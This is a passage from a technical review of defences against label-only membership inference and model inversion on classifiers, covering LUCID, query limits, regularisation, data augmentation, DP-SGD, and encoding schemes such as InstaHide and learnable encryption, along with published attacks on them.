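It's also unclear why the defence works. Jin and colleagues argue that the attacker's probes fall inside the distance $R$ and so all get the same label. But with $\sigma = 0.05$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is only 0.064. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing each value in a 64 by 64 colour image by about 0.15 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. BREP-MI compares whole generated faces, which surely differ by far more. Perhaps the defence works mainly because generated faces lose their label under noise more easily than photographs do. If so, an attacker might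 get around it by choosing faces that withstand noise.

An attacker could also copy the model first. Jin and colleagues found that Robust Privacy does little to prevent copying. On CIFAR-10, the copy got worse mainly as the defended model did. LOKT attacks such a copy, and it had already done much better than BREP-MI against two training-time defences. Nobody has yet run LOKT against Robust Privacy, so the 4% result applies to only one attack.

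### Adding noise only where one example matters

None of these defences limits what the labels can reveal about a single training example. In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) present LUCID, a system that does. They observe that most labels would be the same if any one example had been missing from the training set. Those labels can't reveal whether the example was there, so only the others need noise.

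The guarantee is individual differential privacy. Ordinary differential privacy compares every possible pair of training sets that differ in one example. The individual version fixes the owner's actual training set $S$ and compares it only with sets $S'$ that differ from it in one example:

$$e^{-\epsilon}\Pr[A(S') \in Y] \le \Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A(S') \in Y].$$

A hospital can protect its own patients with much less noise than a method that protects every possible dataset would need.

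The direct way to find the harmless labels is to train one network on all the data and, for each example, another network on everything except that example, then submit every query to all of them. The service returns the label if all the networks agree and a random label if they don't. This lowered accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points on average, but each answer took about 25 seconds and the owner had to keep thousands of networks in memory.

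LUCID replaces the vote with a threshold on confidence. Let $C_c(x)$ be the lead of class $c$ over the runner-up in the full network's output, and $C_c^{-j}(x)$ the same lead in the network trained without example $j$. The threshold for class $c$ is

$$\beta_c = \max\left\{C_c(x) : C_c^{-j}(x) \le 0 \text{ for some } j\right\},$$

the largest lead at which leaving out one example could still change the label. The maximum is over all possible inputs, so no amount of testing can establish it. LUCID computes an upper bound by solving an optimisation problem. To avoid solving it for thousands of networks, LUCID merges similar ones into a single network whose weights are ranges, wide enough to cover them all. If the result is too loose, it splits the group with the highest bound into smaller groups and tries again.

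Suppose the threshold for "spam" is 0.05. An account with outputs of 0.60 for "spam" and 0.40 for "genuine" has a lead of 0.20, so the service returns "spam". With outputs of 0.52 and 0.48, the lead is only 0.04, so the service draws a label at random. The predicted label is $e^{\epsilon/2}$ times as likely to be drawn as any other. With two classes, its probability is 50% at $\epsilon = 0$ and 62% at $\epsilon = 1$. The service stores the drawn label and returns it whenever it receives the same input, so repeating a query doesn't average out the noise.

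On average, LUCID lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points at $\epsilon = 0$, while the two private training methods lowered it by 12.7 points, even though their guarantees had a larger $\epsilon$. Results for private training varied widely. At $\epsilon = 1$, the better of the two methods lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and LUCID by 1.1, while on a few networks private training did no better than guessing. Private training also limits what the whole model reveals, however many queries the attacker makes, whereas LUCID's $\epsilon$ applies to each query, and the privacy losses add up over the queries that get noise. After 2,500 such queries at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the total is 500, which is too high to rule anything out. Against boundary search, which deliberately stays close to the boundary, only $\epsilon = 0$ offers much protection.

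The narrower guarantee has other limits. It covers the removal of only one example from the actual training set. Ordinary differential privacy would also imply a bound for removing ten, such as ten scans from one patient, but this guarantee does not. It also treats the thresholds as fixed. An owner who had trained without a certain patient would have computed slightly different thresholds, so the region with random labels would have a different edge. An attacker might learn something by locating that edge. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measured accuracy and ran no attacks, so nobody knows how much an attacker could learn this way.

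LUCID is also far from usable on images. The experiments covered 11 small networks, most with two layers of 50 or 100 neurons, on four two-class tabular datasets, including census records and credit defaults. Finding the thresholds took 4.8 hours on average, after training one network for each example.

The method suits only models that hardly overfit, so faster computers alone would not make it practical. The VGG-16 from the DHAttack experiments classified all its training images correctly but only 75.6% of new ones. If each training image were left out in turn, the network would probably misclassify roughly a quarter of them, as it does with new images. The network trained on all the images is probably very confident about many of that quarter, so the thresholds would have to lie above that confidence, and nearly every query would get a random label.

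### Limiting and monitoring queries

An owner can limit how many answers each user gets without changing the answers themselves. If each account could submit 1,000 queries a day, one account would need the following time to submit as many queries as the earlier experiments used.

| Attack | Goal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gap attack or OSLO | test 1,000 candidates | 1 day |
| DHAttack | test 1,000 candidates | 50 days (20 to label similar images, 30 for the candidates) |
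| Boundary search | test 1,000 candidates | 6.8 years |
| BREP-MI | reconstruct one person | 60 days |
| Diffusion method | reconstruct 530 people | 2.3 years |
| LOKT | reconstruct up to 1,000 people | 35 years |

The limit does nothing against attacks that send one query per candidate, including the label-only attack with the best published results at a low false-positive rate. It's a real obstacle to reconstruction as long as attackers can't open more accounts. An attacker with 100 accounts can run LOKT in about four months. A limit therefore makes more sense for a hospital system whose users all log in under their own names than for a public website with free registration.

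Monitoring queries would also miss some attacks. A service can look for long runs of nearly identical images, which would expose boundary search and the noise attack. DHAttack's 30 steps towards a white image are also recognisable as a series, though a patient attacker can spread them over weeks and mix in other queries. *Res-MIA* (2026) points out that label-only attacks often depend on how easily the attacker can produce meaningful variations of an input, so rejecting images that look artificially altered might stop some one-query attacks. But the gap attack submits the candidate image unaltered, so a filter cannot distinguish its query from an ordinary one.

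## Training the model so that it memorises less

Limiting queries or distorting the answers doesn't remove whatever the network has memorised. A developer who can retrain the model may be able to make it memorise less. Most ways of doing this are standard measures against overfitting, which developers use anyway because they tend to raise accuracy on new images. Differentially private training usually lowers accuracy, but it guarantees a limit on how much any single training image can influence the model.

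### Ordinary measures against overfitting

The simplest measure is to collect more training images, which made DHAttack much less successful in Li and colleagues' tests. But many owners have no more images and can only change how the network learns from the ones they have.

Dropout ignores a random share of the network's weights in each training step, so the network can't rely on a small group of them to recognise an image. A weight penalty adds $\lambda \lVert w \rVert$ to the loss, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the overall size of the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network towards smaller weights and simpler rules. Adversarial regularisation trains a membership classifier alongside the target and penalises the target when that classifier succeeds.

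Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested these measures in 2020 on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,500 training images. With most of them, the gap attack alone still reached a balanced accuracy of 60% or more, which implies a train-test gap of at least 20 percentage points. Only strong L2 weight penalties ($\lambda \ge 1$) and differentially private training consistently reduced the leak. Both greatly lowered test accuracy, because the network no longer learned enough from its training images.

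Adversarial regularisation looked much more effective against the score-based attack than against label-only attacks. It brought the score-based attack to within three points of guessing but hardly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so the gap attack still worked. The target model had learned to produce scores that mislead an attack classifier, which it can do without classifying more new images correctly. The other label-only attacks did at most three points better than the gap attack, so the defence had some effect, but test accuracy was only 20% to 45%.

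Other changes to the loss may have the same weakness. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) make the losses on training images vary more, so that they overlap with the losses on new images. On CIFAR-10, this left a loss-based attack with an advantage of 18.4%, compared with 29.7% for dropout, and didn't lower test accuracy. They describe the method's value against label-only attacks as unexplored. It may not help, because spreading out the losses of correctly classified images doesn't by itself change any label.

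### Unusual images

A defence that works on average may still fail for unusual images, such as the only scan of a rare tumour, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues also attacked outliers separately. They ran each candidate through a shadow model and recorded the activity in its second-last layer, which summarises the features the network detects in the image. They counted a candidate as an outlier if it had fewer than ten close neighbours by this measure, and set the cut-off for "close" so that 2% of candidates qualified.

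When attackers used boundary search on outlier images, they were more often right that an image was in the training data. Strong weight penalties and private training still stopped the attack. An attacker can pick out the outliers without querying the target, so a developer who reports only an average over all images understates the danger to the people most at risk.

### Later tests of weight penalties and dropout

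Weight penalties have since done well on tabular data. Khalil and colleagues trained a network on the Purchase records with a weight penalty of $\lambda = 0.005$. It classified 77.8% of its training records and 76.2% of new ones correctly, and the attack's AUC was 50.9%. The penalty protected the training records about as well as private training did, with much better accuracy. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, made the leak worse even though it raised training accuracy.

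Oksuz and colleagues ran boundary search on networks trained on 1,600 records of visited places.

| Training | Test accuracy | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.8% | 89.2% |
| Dropout, 80% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| Weight penalty, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Private training, $\epsilon = 200$ | 60.9% | 83.3% |
| Private training, $\epsilon = 20$ | 60.0% | 76.4% |

The weight penalty improved both accuracy and privacy, so there is no reason to leave it out, but the attack still worked well. Oksuz and colleagues did not try a stronger penalty. Private training at $\epsilon = 20$ lowered test accuracy by less than one point, although they conclude that private training reduces utility considerably. Agreement with the undefended model's labels fell sharply, but this matters little to a user who wants correct answers.

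For images, the results are still similar to those of 2020. *OSLO* tested weight penalties, dropout, adversarial regularisation and private training on CIFAR-10 against its one-query attack. They worked only when they were strong enough to lower test accuracy.

### When altered copies help the attacker

Training on altered copies of each image (data augmentation) reduces overfitting, so one would expect it to reduce leakage.

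Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 2,500 images and all their shifted copies. With shifts of five pixels, test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the train-test gap narrowed. The score-based attack and boundary search both got weaker, but the attack that submits shifted copies got stronger. It did better than the score-based attack had done on the network trained without shifted copies.

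This happens because the network was trained on the original and 20 shifted copies of each member. It may label a non-member's original image correctly but mislabel several of its shifted copies, and the attacker can see this from the labels. The train-test gap on the original images can therefore shrink while the gap on the shifted copies grows.

In that experiment, Choquette-Choo and colleagues had the attacker query the exact copies used in training, to show the largest possible leak. They then attacked a network with 96% test accuracy whose training randomly flipped and shifted images and blanked out patches. The attacker submitted 1,000 randomly altered copies of each candidate and did at least as well as the score-based attack. Even the gap attack improved, because augmentation and the other measures had raised training accuracy more than test accuracy.

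Training on adversarial examples can backfire in a similar way. It teaches the network to keep its label when somebody alters a training image slightly, and boundary attacks treat this stability as a sign of membership. In *OSLO*'s experiments, adversarial training lowered test accuracy from 82.6% to 73.8%. When the attacker trained the shadow models in the same way, the attack found 15.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 7.8% at 0.9% on the ordinary network. *OSLO* concludes that adversarial training isn't a sufficient defence, but these figures suggest that it made the leak worse.

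### When altered copies help the developer

Two studies from 2026 find that augmentation protects members very well. In one, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, an attack identified 19.56% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when the developer used no augmentation. Well-chosen augmentation reduced the attack's success by a factor of up to 100.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues added one kind of alteration after another on CIFAR-10 and attacked the networks with LiRA. The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on unseen images divided by the average loss on training images.

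| Alterations during training | Loss ratio | Test accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 714 | 93.0% | 8.47% |
| The same, plus blanked-out patches | 26 | 93.8% | 5.93% |
| The same, plus rotations | 9.2 | 93.1% | 4.20% |
| The same, plus colour changes and patches from other images | 1.35 | 91.3% | 0.78% |

Adding 10% dropout to the second of these recipes lowered the share of members found from 5.93% to 3.21% and reduced accuracy by about one point.

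The variety of the alterations probably accounts for much of the difference from 2020. A network can memorise 21 fixed versions of each of 2,500 images, but when the developer combines six kinds of random change, it hardly ever trains on the same version twice. Its loss then stays high even on the training images, which leaves any attack with less evidence of which images it was trained on.

LiRA uses confidence scores, however, so the table doesn't show how well the label-only attack that uses altered copies would work on these networks. A developer who relies on augmentation should also run that attack, using the same alterations as in training.

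### Pre-training on public images

A network that has already learned edges, textures and shapes from public images has less to learn from the private ones. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, then adapted it to CIFAR-10. When they retrained only the last layer, no label-only attack beat the gap attack. Retraining the whole network gave higher accuracy but leaked more.

Pre-training also made private training lose much less accuracy. Combining the two reduced leakage with only a small loss of accuracy, which was the best compromise of all the measures tested. The combination protects only the private images, so the images used for pre-training have to be ones that nobody minds revealing.

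Retraining only the last layer is not safe by itself when there are few private images. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) retrained only the last layer of a large pre-trained network and attacked the result with LiRA.

| Private images per class | Members found at a false-positive rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 16 | 55% |
| 64 | 15% |
| 256 | 6% |
| 1,024 | 4% |

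These results come from attacks that use the model's scores, and attacks that see only its labels may identify fewer training images. But a hospital with 16 scans per class should not assume that pre-training keeps those scans from being identified.

### How private training works

The standard method of differentially private training is DP-SGD. It modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which repeatedly takes a small batch of images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. DP-SGD does not alter the images, unlike methods that add noise to them before training.

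1. The computer draws a random batch, including each training image with a small probability $q$.
2. For each image $i$ in the batch, it calculates the gradient $g_i$, which lists how the loss on that image would change with each weight.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit $C$ to that limit:
$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right).$$
4. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry. It then divides by the batch size and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
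5. It adds the privacy cost of this step to a running total and stops training before the total exceeds the chosen $\epsilon$.

Suppose $C = 1$. An odd image that the network gets badly wrong might have a gradient of length 8, which the third step cuts to 1. The same step leaves a typical image's gradient of length 0.3 unchanged. If $\sigma = 1$, the noise on each weight is typically as large as the biggest change any single image can cause, so it hides that image's contribution well. If 250 images all pull a weight in the same direction, their contributions add up and may stand out from the noise, so the network can still learn what many images have in common.

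The fifth step requires some theory, which Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, set out. An image that isn't in the batch can't leak in that step. If a step satisfies $\epsilon_0$-differential privacy for the batch, it therefore satisfies a stronger guarantee for the whole training set:

$$\epsilon_{\text{step}} = \ln\left(1 + q\,(e^{\epsilon_0} - 1)\right).$$

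With $\epsilon_0 = 1$ and $q = 0.005$, this is about 0.0086 per step. Adding up 20,000 such steps would still give a total of 171, which is too large to be useful. Practical software uses Rényi accounting, a tighter calculation that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of assuming the worst case at every step. This makes totals below 10 possible.

### The limit on every attack

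Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $S$ a training set that contains a certain image, and $S'$ the same set with that image replaced by another. The attacker examines the trained model and decides whether the image was in the training set. Let $Y$ be the set of models for which the attacker decides that it was.

If the developer trained on $S$, the accusation is right, and its probability is the true-positive rate for this image. If the developer trained on $S'$, the accusation is wrong, and its probability is the false-positive rate. The definition of differential privacy then gives

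$$\text{TPR} = \Pr[A(S) \in Y] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in Y] + \delta = e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta.$$

This holds for every image, so it also holds for averages over many images. The constant $\delta$ is usually tiny. At $10^{-5}$, it adds 0.001 percentage points to the limit.

With $\delta = 0$ and $\epsilon = 1$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. With $\epsilon = 8$, the formula gives 298%, which doesn't constrain the attack because no attack can find more than 100% of members. At this false-positive rate, the limit reaches 100% when $\epsilon$ is about 6.9, so the formula provides no useful limit above that value.

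Dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate also limits how reliable an accusation can be.

| $\epsilon$ | Most members found at 0.1% false positives | Highest precision, half the candidates are members | Highest precision, 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | no limit | 99.97% | 96.8% |

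*Limits for $\delta = 0$.*

At $\epsilon = 1$, an attacker whose candidates include 1% members can't get more than 2.7% of accusations right, however many queries they make.

The same limit applies whether the attacker sees labels or scores, because the service calculates both from the model's weights. Whatever rule the attacker applies to these answers, some set $Y$ of models would lead to an accusation, and the inequality holds for every such set. Further queries don't weaken the guarantee, whereas LUCID's guarantee weakens with each noisy answer. Attackers who see only labels may find fewer members than the limit allows, and fewer than attackers who see scores, but the guarantee doesn't ensure either.

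The guarantee normally covers one image, not one person. If a patient contributed ten photographs, the factor for all of them together is $e^{10\epsilon}$, or about 22,000 at $\epsilon = 1$. A developer who wants to protect patients has to limit and hide each patient's total contribution. This also matters for model inversion, because a face-recognition model learns what a person looks like from all of that person's photographs.

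### What private training costs

Li and colleagues ran DHAttack on VGG-16 networks that they had trained with DP-SGD on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Training | $\epsilon$ | Test accuracy | Members found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 75.6% | 1.56% | 71.8% |
| Shortened gradients, no noise | none | 57.5% | 0.83% | 70.6% |
| $\sigma = 0.2$ | 1,523 | 58.1% | 0.20% | 53.8% |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 43 | 48.2% | 0.09% | 51.5% |
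| $\sigma = 1$ | 6 | 37.7% | 0.12% | 50.2% |

*Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.*

Clipping the gradients lowered the classifier's accuracy by 18 points and hardly changed the attack's AUC. Adding a little noise then removed most of the leak without lowering accuracy further, although the $\epsilon$ of 1,523 is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. At noise levels of $\sigma = 0.5$ and above, the attack did no better than picking images at random.

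Two other defences did less well against DHAttack on the same architecture. MixupMMD, which adds a penalty meant to narrow the train-test gap, left 0.22% of members exposed, and LDL, which averages over noisy copies, left 0.54% exposed.

A little noise may be enough against this attack and for typical images. But even $\epsilon = 6$ would permit an attack that finds 40% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the protection in the table depends on the attack's weakness as well as on the noise. The calculation of $\epsilon$ is also very cautious, because it allows for an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, and someone who sees only the finished model's labels has far less information.

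*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) sets the noise from a target for membership inference and tests the result on one deliberately conspicuous image, a cat labelled as a deer. In each of 150 trials, the researchers trained one network on 44,999 CIFAR-10 images and another on the same images plus the cat, then tried to tell which network had been trained on the cat.

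The attack judged both networks correctly in 4 trials and exactly one of them in the other 146, so it was right 51.3% of the time. The networks trained with the cat got higher membership scores on average, but the scores varied so much from trial to trial that in those 146 trials both networks fell on the same side of the threshold. An attacker who sees only one network could therefore hardly use the difference in average scores.

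The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how well the developer tunes the training. Rao and colleagues list the best published accuracies for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 without pre-training as 56.4% at $\epsilon = 1$, 73.5% at $\epsilon = 4$ and 81.4% at $\epsilon = 8$. The same architecture exceeds 95% without privacy. With DP-SGD at $\epsilon = 6$, it reached 78.8%, more than twice the accuracy of Li and colleagues' VGG-16, which had far fewer training images. Li and colleagues' table therefore overstates how much private training has to reduce accuracy, though the loss at $\epsilon = 1$ is still severe.

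Rao and colleagues report much higher accuracy with their own method, 83.0% at $\epsilon = 1$ and 88.6% at $\epsilon = 8$, compared with 92.4% without privacy. The method adds randomness to the network's scores during training rather than to the gradients. It is meant to protect only the images and treats their labels as public, which wouldn't suit a hospital whose labels are diagnoses.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It assumes that once the scores are random, the rest of the training step uses only those scores and the public labels. But the gradient also depends on the original image, because the changes to the first layer's weights are calculated from its pixel values. Unless somebody closes this gap, the stated $\epsilon$ doesn't support the limits in the table above, and an owner using the method should judge it by attacking the finished model, as with dropout or a weight penalty.

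## Encrypting or encoding the training images

A hospital that trains a classifier on a rented server has to send its scans to the company that runs the server. If the hospital encrypts or encodes the scans first, neither the company nor a thief who breaks in can view them directly. But once the classifier is in use, information about the scans could leak separately to outsiders who send it pictures and read the predicted labels.

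In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) call protection against the first leak physical privacy and protection against the second functional privacy. A training scheme has physical privacy if nobody learns more than the finished model reveals. A scheme that output a plain copy of the training data would meet this definition, so they want a separate analysis of what the output reveals.

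Standard encryption would hide the scans completely, but a network can't learn patterns from the encrypted scans through ordinary training. Schemes for encrypting or encoding training images therefore leave some structure for the network to learn from, and attackers can try to use the same structure.

### Learnable image encryption

Learnable encryption uses a secret key to scramble an image so that a network can still learn from it. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) describes a common version.

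1. The owner cuts the image into square blocks and rearranges them in an order set by the key.
2. The owner rotates or mirrors each block as the key dictates.
3. In about half of the blocks, the owner inverts the brightness, replacing each value $p$ with $255 - p$.
4. The owner swaps the red, green and blue values within each block.

A block of four grey pixels might have brightness 10 and 20 in the top row and 30 and 40 in the bottom row. If the key moves the block to another corner of the image, gives it a quarter turn clockwise and inverts it, the turn changes the top row to 30 and 10 and the bottom row to 40 and 20. The inversion then changes the top row to 225 and 245 and the bottom row to 215 and 235.

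A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 16 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so there are $16! \times 8^{16} \times 2^{16} \times 6^{16}$ possible keys, or about $10^{45}$, which is too many to try. The owner normally uses one key for all training images and all later queries, so that the network always receives the same pattern in the same encrypted form.

Two images encrypted with the same key are exactly as far apart as the originals. Moving pixels around doesn't change the differences between the images, and inverting a block only reverses the sign of those differences. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, therefore gives each new image the same label as it would without encryption. Kiya and colleagues present this as an advantage because the owner loses no accuracy, but the labels also reveal exactly as much about the training images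 as before.

Many neural networks, however, rely on patterns across neighbouring pixels, which scrambling breaks up. Chuman and Kiya (2021), in *Block Scrambling Image Encryption Used in Combination with Data Augmentation*, note that scrambling generally lowers accuracy. Lower accuracy could make the second leak worse. If test accuracy falls from 90% to 80% while the network still classifies every training image correctly, the gap attack's balanced accuracy rises from 55% to 60%.

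### InstaHide

Huang, Song, Li and Arora took a different approach in *InstaHide* (2020). They mix each private image with others and then flip pixel signs at random. With pixel values between −1 and 1, the encoded image is

$$m = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \lambda_3 u_3 + \dots + \lambda_k u_k).$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are private images, and the $u$s are public images, for instance from the internet. The random weights $\lambda$ add up to one. The mask $\sigma$ contains a random +1 or −1 for every pixel, and $\circ$ multiplies each pixel by its own sign. The owner mixes the labels of the two private images with the same weights.

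Suppose $k = 4$ and one pixel has the values 0.8 and −0.4 in the two private images and 0.2 and 0.6 in the two public ones. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mixture is 0.32 − 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.30. The encoded pixel is then 0.30 or −0.30 with equal probability. If the first private image shows a mole and the second a wart, the label is 0.4 mole and 0.3 wart.

The owner makes a new encoding of each image for every pass through the training data, typically 50 or 100 in all.

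### Who encodes the queries

Whether an outsider can attack the finished classifier depends on who encodes the queries. Let $E$ be the encoding and $f$ the network trained on encoded images. If users submit ordinary images and the service encodes them, the label for an image $x$ is $f(E(x))$. The outsider can then run the gap attack as on any other classifier, even without knowing that $E$ exists.

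The same goes for boundary search, DHAttack and reconstruction with BREP-MI, which need only labels for inputs the attacker chooses. Learnable encryption under a fixed key even leaves an image's distance to the decision boundary unchanged, because it preserves the size of any change to the image.

If users have to encrypt their queries with a secret key, an outsider without the key can't query the network properly. A plain photograph is a meaningless input to the network, so its predicted label will probably be right about as often for non-members as for members. But the network may have memorised just as much, and anyone with the key can still test for membership, including every doctor whose software contains it and anyone who steals it.

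The company that runs the server has the encrypted training images but not the key. With a fixed key, a photograph always encrypts to the same image. If a doctor submits a photograph that was in the training set, the company can find an exact match among its stored images, so it doesn't need membership inference.

Other schemes don't depend on a shared secret. Chuman and Kiya propose a different key for every image and tested a network on CIFAR-10 with four keys per training image. A network that accepts images scrambled with any key will also accept an image that an outsider scrambles with their own key. InstaHide's random signs aren't a shared key either. By default, the user encodes a query several times and the network's predictions are averaged, which an outsider can also do. *InstaHide* reports that skipping this step works on CIFAR-10, but not on the larger images of ImageNet.

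| How the service handles queries | What an outsider needs for a label-only test |
|---|---|
| The service encodes them | the plain image |
| Users encrypt them with a shared secret key | the plain image and the key |
| Users scramble or mix them at random | the plain image and the published method |
| The network accepts plain images | the plain image |

Anyone judging a claim that encryption defeats membership inference should therefore check whether the attacker submitted plain or encrypted images. An attack that sends plain images to a network trained on encrypted ones will probably be right about 50% of the time, however much the network has memorised.

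### What mixing does by itself

InstaHide might still reduce the second leak for a reason that has nothing to do with secrecy. Developers already used a simpler form of mixing, called mixup, against overfitting. It blends two training images and their labels:

$$\tilde x = \beta x_i + (1-\beta)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \beta y_i + (1-\beta)y_j,$$

with a new random $\beta$ each time. Like other random alterations, this makes single images harder to memorise. *MIST* (2023) cites earlier evidence that this narrows the train-test gap and makes membership inference harder.

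Studies disagree on how much such protection helps. In their comparison of nine attacks, He and colleagues found that random alterations during training reduced leakage and improved accuracy. In *When Does Data Augmentation Help With Membership Inference Attacks?*, Kaya and Dumitras (2021) found that alterations chosen to improve accuracy didn't reduce the risk. Stronger alterations did, but they lowered accuracy, and their effect resembled that of stopping training early.

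Testing with a weak attack can also make the protection look more effective than it is. In *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020), an attack that uses a set of altered copies of the candidate image was right 70.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 61.9% for the best earlier attack. A tester should likewise attack an InstaHide network with many mixtures of the candidate image and public images, since these resemble its training inputs.

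The tester can check whether the random signs add protection by training a second network on the same mixtures without the signs. Any protection that both networks have comes from the mixing.

### Why a useful encoding can't hide everything

An encoding that hid every image perfectly would stop both leaks, because a network can't reveal information it never received. Carlini, Deng and colleagues proved that a useful encoding generally can't hide every image perfectly.

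Their argument about encodings of single images relies on the fact that a network can learn from them. Suppose an attacker has two images of the same class and an encoding of one of them. The attacker trains classifiers on other encodings to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions about the original image, such as whether it is mostly dark. They then run these classifiers on the encoding and compare the answers with the two images. With 100 independent questions and classifiers that are right 75% of the time, about 75 answers will fit the right image and about 50 will fit the other, so the attacker will almost always pick the right one.

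This requires one encoding that works for many tasks. An owner with a single task could replace each image with its correct label, which would make all images of a class look the same. For a single task, the researchers proved that either an attacker can tell encodings apart or the scheme can be used to build an almost perfect classifier. Most image tasks have no such classifier, so complete secrecy isn't possible for them either.

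Another theorem covers any way of encoding a whole training set, and its attacker uses only labels. The proof starts with two training sets that lead to models with opposite labels and turns one set into the other by replacing one example at a time, so the labels must change at some point. The replacements happen in three stages of $n$ each, where $n$ is the size of the training set, so at least one replacement must give the attacker an advantage of about $1/(3n)$.

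For 10,000 images, that is about 0.003 percentage points. The theorem disproves the claim that a useful model's labels reveal nothing about any single example, but the leak it guarantees is far too small to matter. The theorem also applies to differentially private training. Only experiments can show whether a particular encoding leaks a lot.

### Recovering images from InstaHide

The experiments on InstaHide's first leak are clear. Carlini, Deng and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the encoded training set.

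1. The attacker removes the signs, so that 0.30 and −0.30 both become 0.30.
2. The attacker trains a network on home-made encodings to tell whether two of them contain the same private image. It was right 91% of the time. A second network, which compares an encoding with four others at once, was right 96% of the time.
3. The attacker groups the encodings by private image and reads the mixing weights from the mixed labels.
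4. The attacker searches for the private images that best explain all the encodings, treating the public images as noise.

InstaHide's developers published 5,000 encodings of 100 secret images as a challenge. The attack recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in under an hour. Mixing in more public images doesn't help the owner, because the average of many images is more like the plain noise that the fourth step assumes.

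Releasing only one encoding per image isn't safe either if the attacker has the public images. In a test with $k = 4$, the researchers trained a generative network to guess the missing signs, then looked for the public images in the mixture and subtracted them one by one. They identified all three public images in 69% of cases. When the guessed signs were also right, subtracting those images left a nearly perfect copy of the private one.

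Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, describe a defence against the original attack and a new attack that gets around it. In the defence, the owner shifts, crops or rotates each image before mixing it, so the pixels of different encodings no longer line up. With this defence, the network that pairs encodings was right only 71% of the time. A new network that gives more weight to the centre of the image raised this to 92%. Another network merges the matching encodings and removes the noise.

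On faces with the strongest alterations, the old attack's reconstructions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.28, where 1 means identical, and the new attack's had 0.63. With weaker alterations and only ten encodings per face, the averages were 0.38 for the old attack and 0.63 for the new one. Altering the images first therefore makes the reconstructions less exact, but doesn't restore the secrecy that InstaHide was meant to provide.

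### Attacks on learnable encryption

Researchers also broke the two simplest forms of learnable encryption without knowing the key. Rearranging the blocks stopped these attacks because it destroys the image's overall layout. In *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) then tried to recover a face's general appearance instead of the exact picture.

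The attacker knows the encryption method and has photographs similar to the training images. The attacker encrypts these photographs with their own keys and trains a generative model to produce a plausible face from an encrypted one. This works because images encrypted under different keys still have much in common, such as their colours. The reconstructions often showed the right skin colour, beard or glasses.

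MaungMaung and Kiya also ran a classifier for 40 facial attributes on the reconstructions. It was right 80.5% of the time on those made with a diffusion model and 76.6% on those made with a GAN, compared with 91.7% on the original photographs. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Many of the attributes, such as baldness, are rare, so always guessing the more common answer would also be right most of the time.

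One extended scheme, which rearranges the blocks and also scrambles the pixels inside each block under a different key, withstood the attack. The GAN could produce only an average face. This is evidence that the scheme protects against one kind of attack, but it doesn't prove that the scheme is secure.

Newer schemes combine similar steps. Amin, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing*, cut medical images into 64 patches, scramble the pixels in each patch, rearrange the patches, invert pixels and swap colours. A network trained on the encrypted images reached 94% accuracy on brain scans and tissue samples. The researchers tested the encryption with two attacks that exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels, and tested the network by corrupting 10% and 20% of its training data. Neither kind of test measures membership leakage. A trained generative model might also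 recover more from the encrypted images than the two older attacks.

### VEIL

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) does run membership tests. It describes VEIL, in which a neural network called an encoder converts each record into a short list of numbers on the owner's own computers. Only these lists go to the outside server, where a second model trains on them.

Samuelson has a stake in the result because he is an executive of Integrated Quantum Technologies, the company behind VEIL. *Integrated Quantum unveils quantum-resilient AI data layer* (Knowles, 2026) reported VEIL's commercial launch in January.

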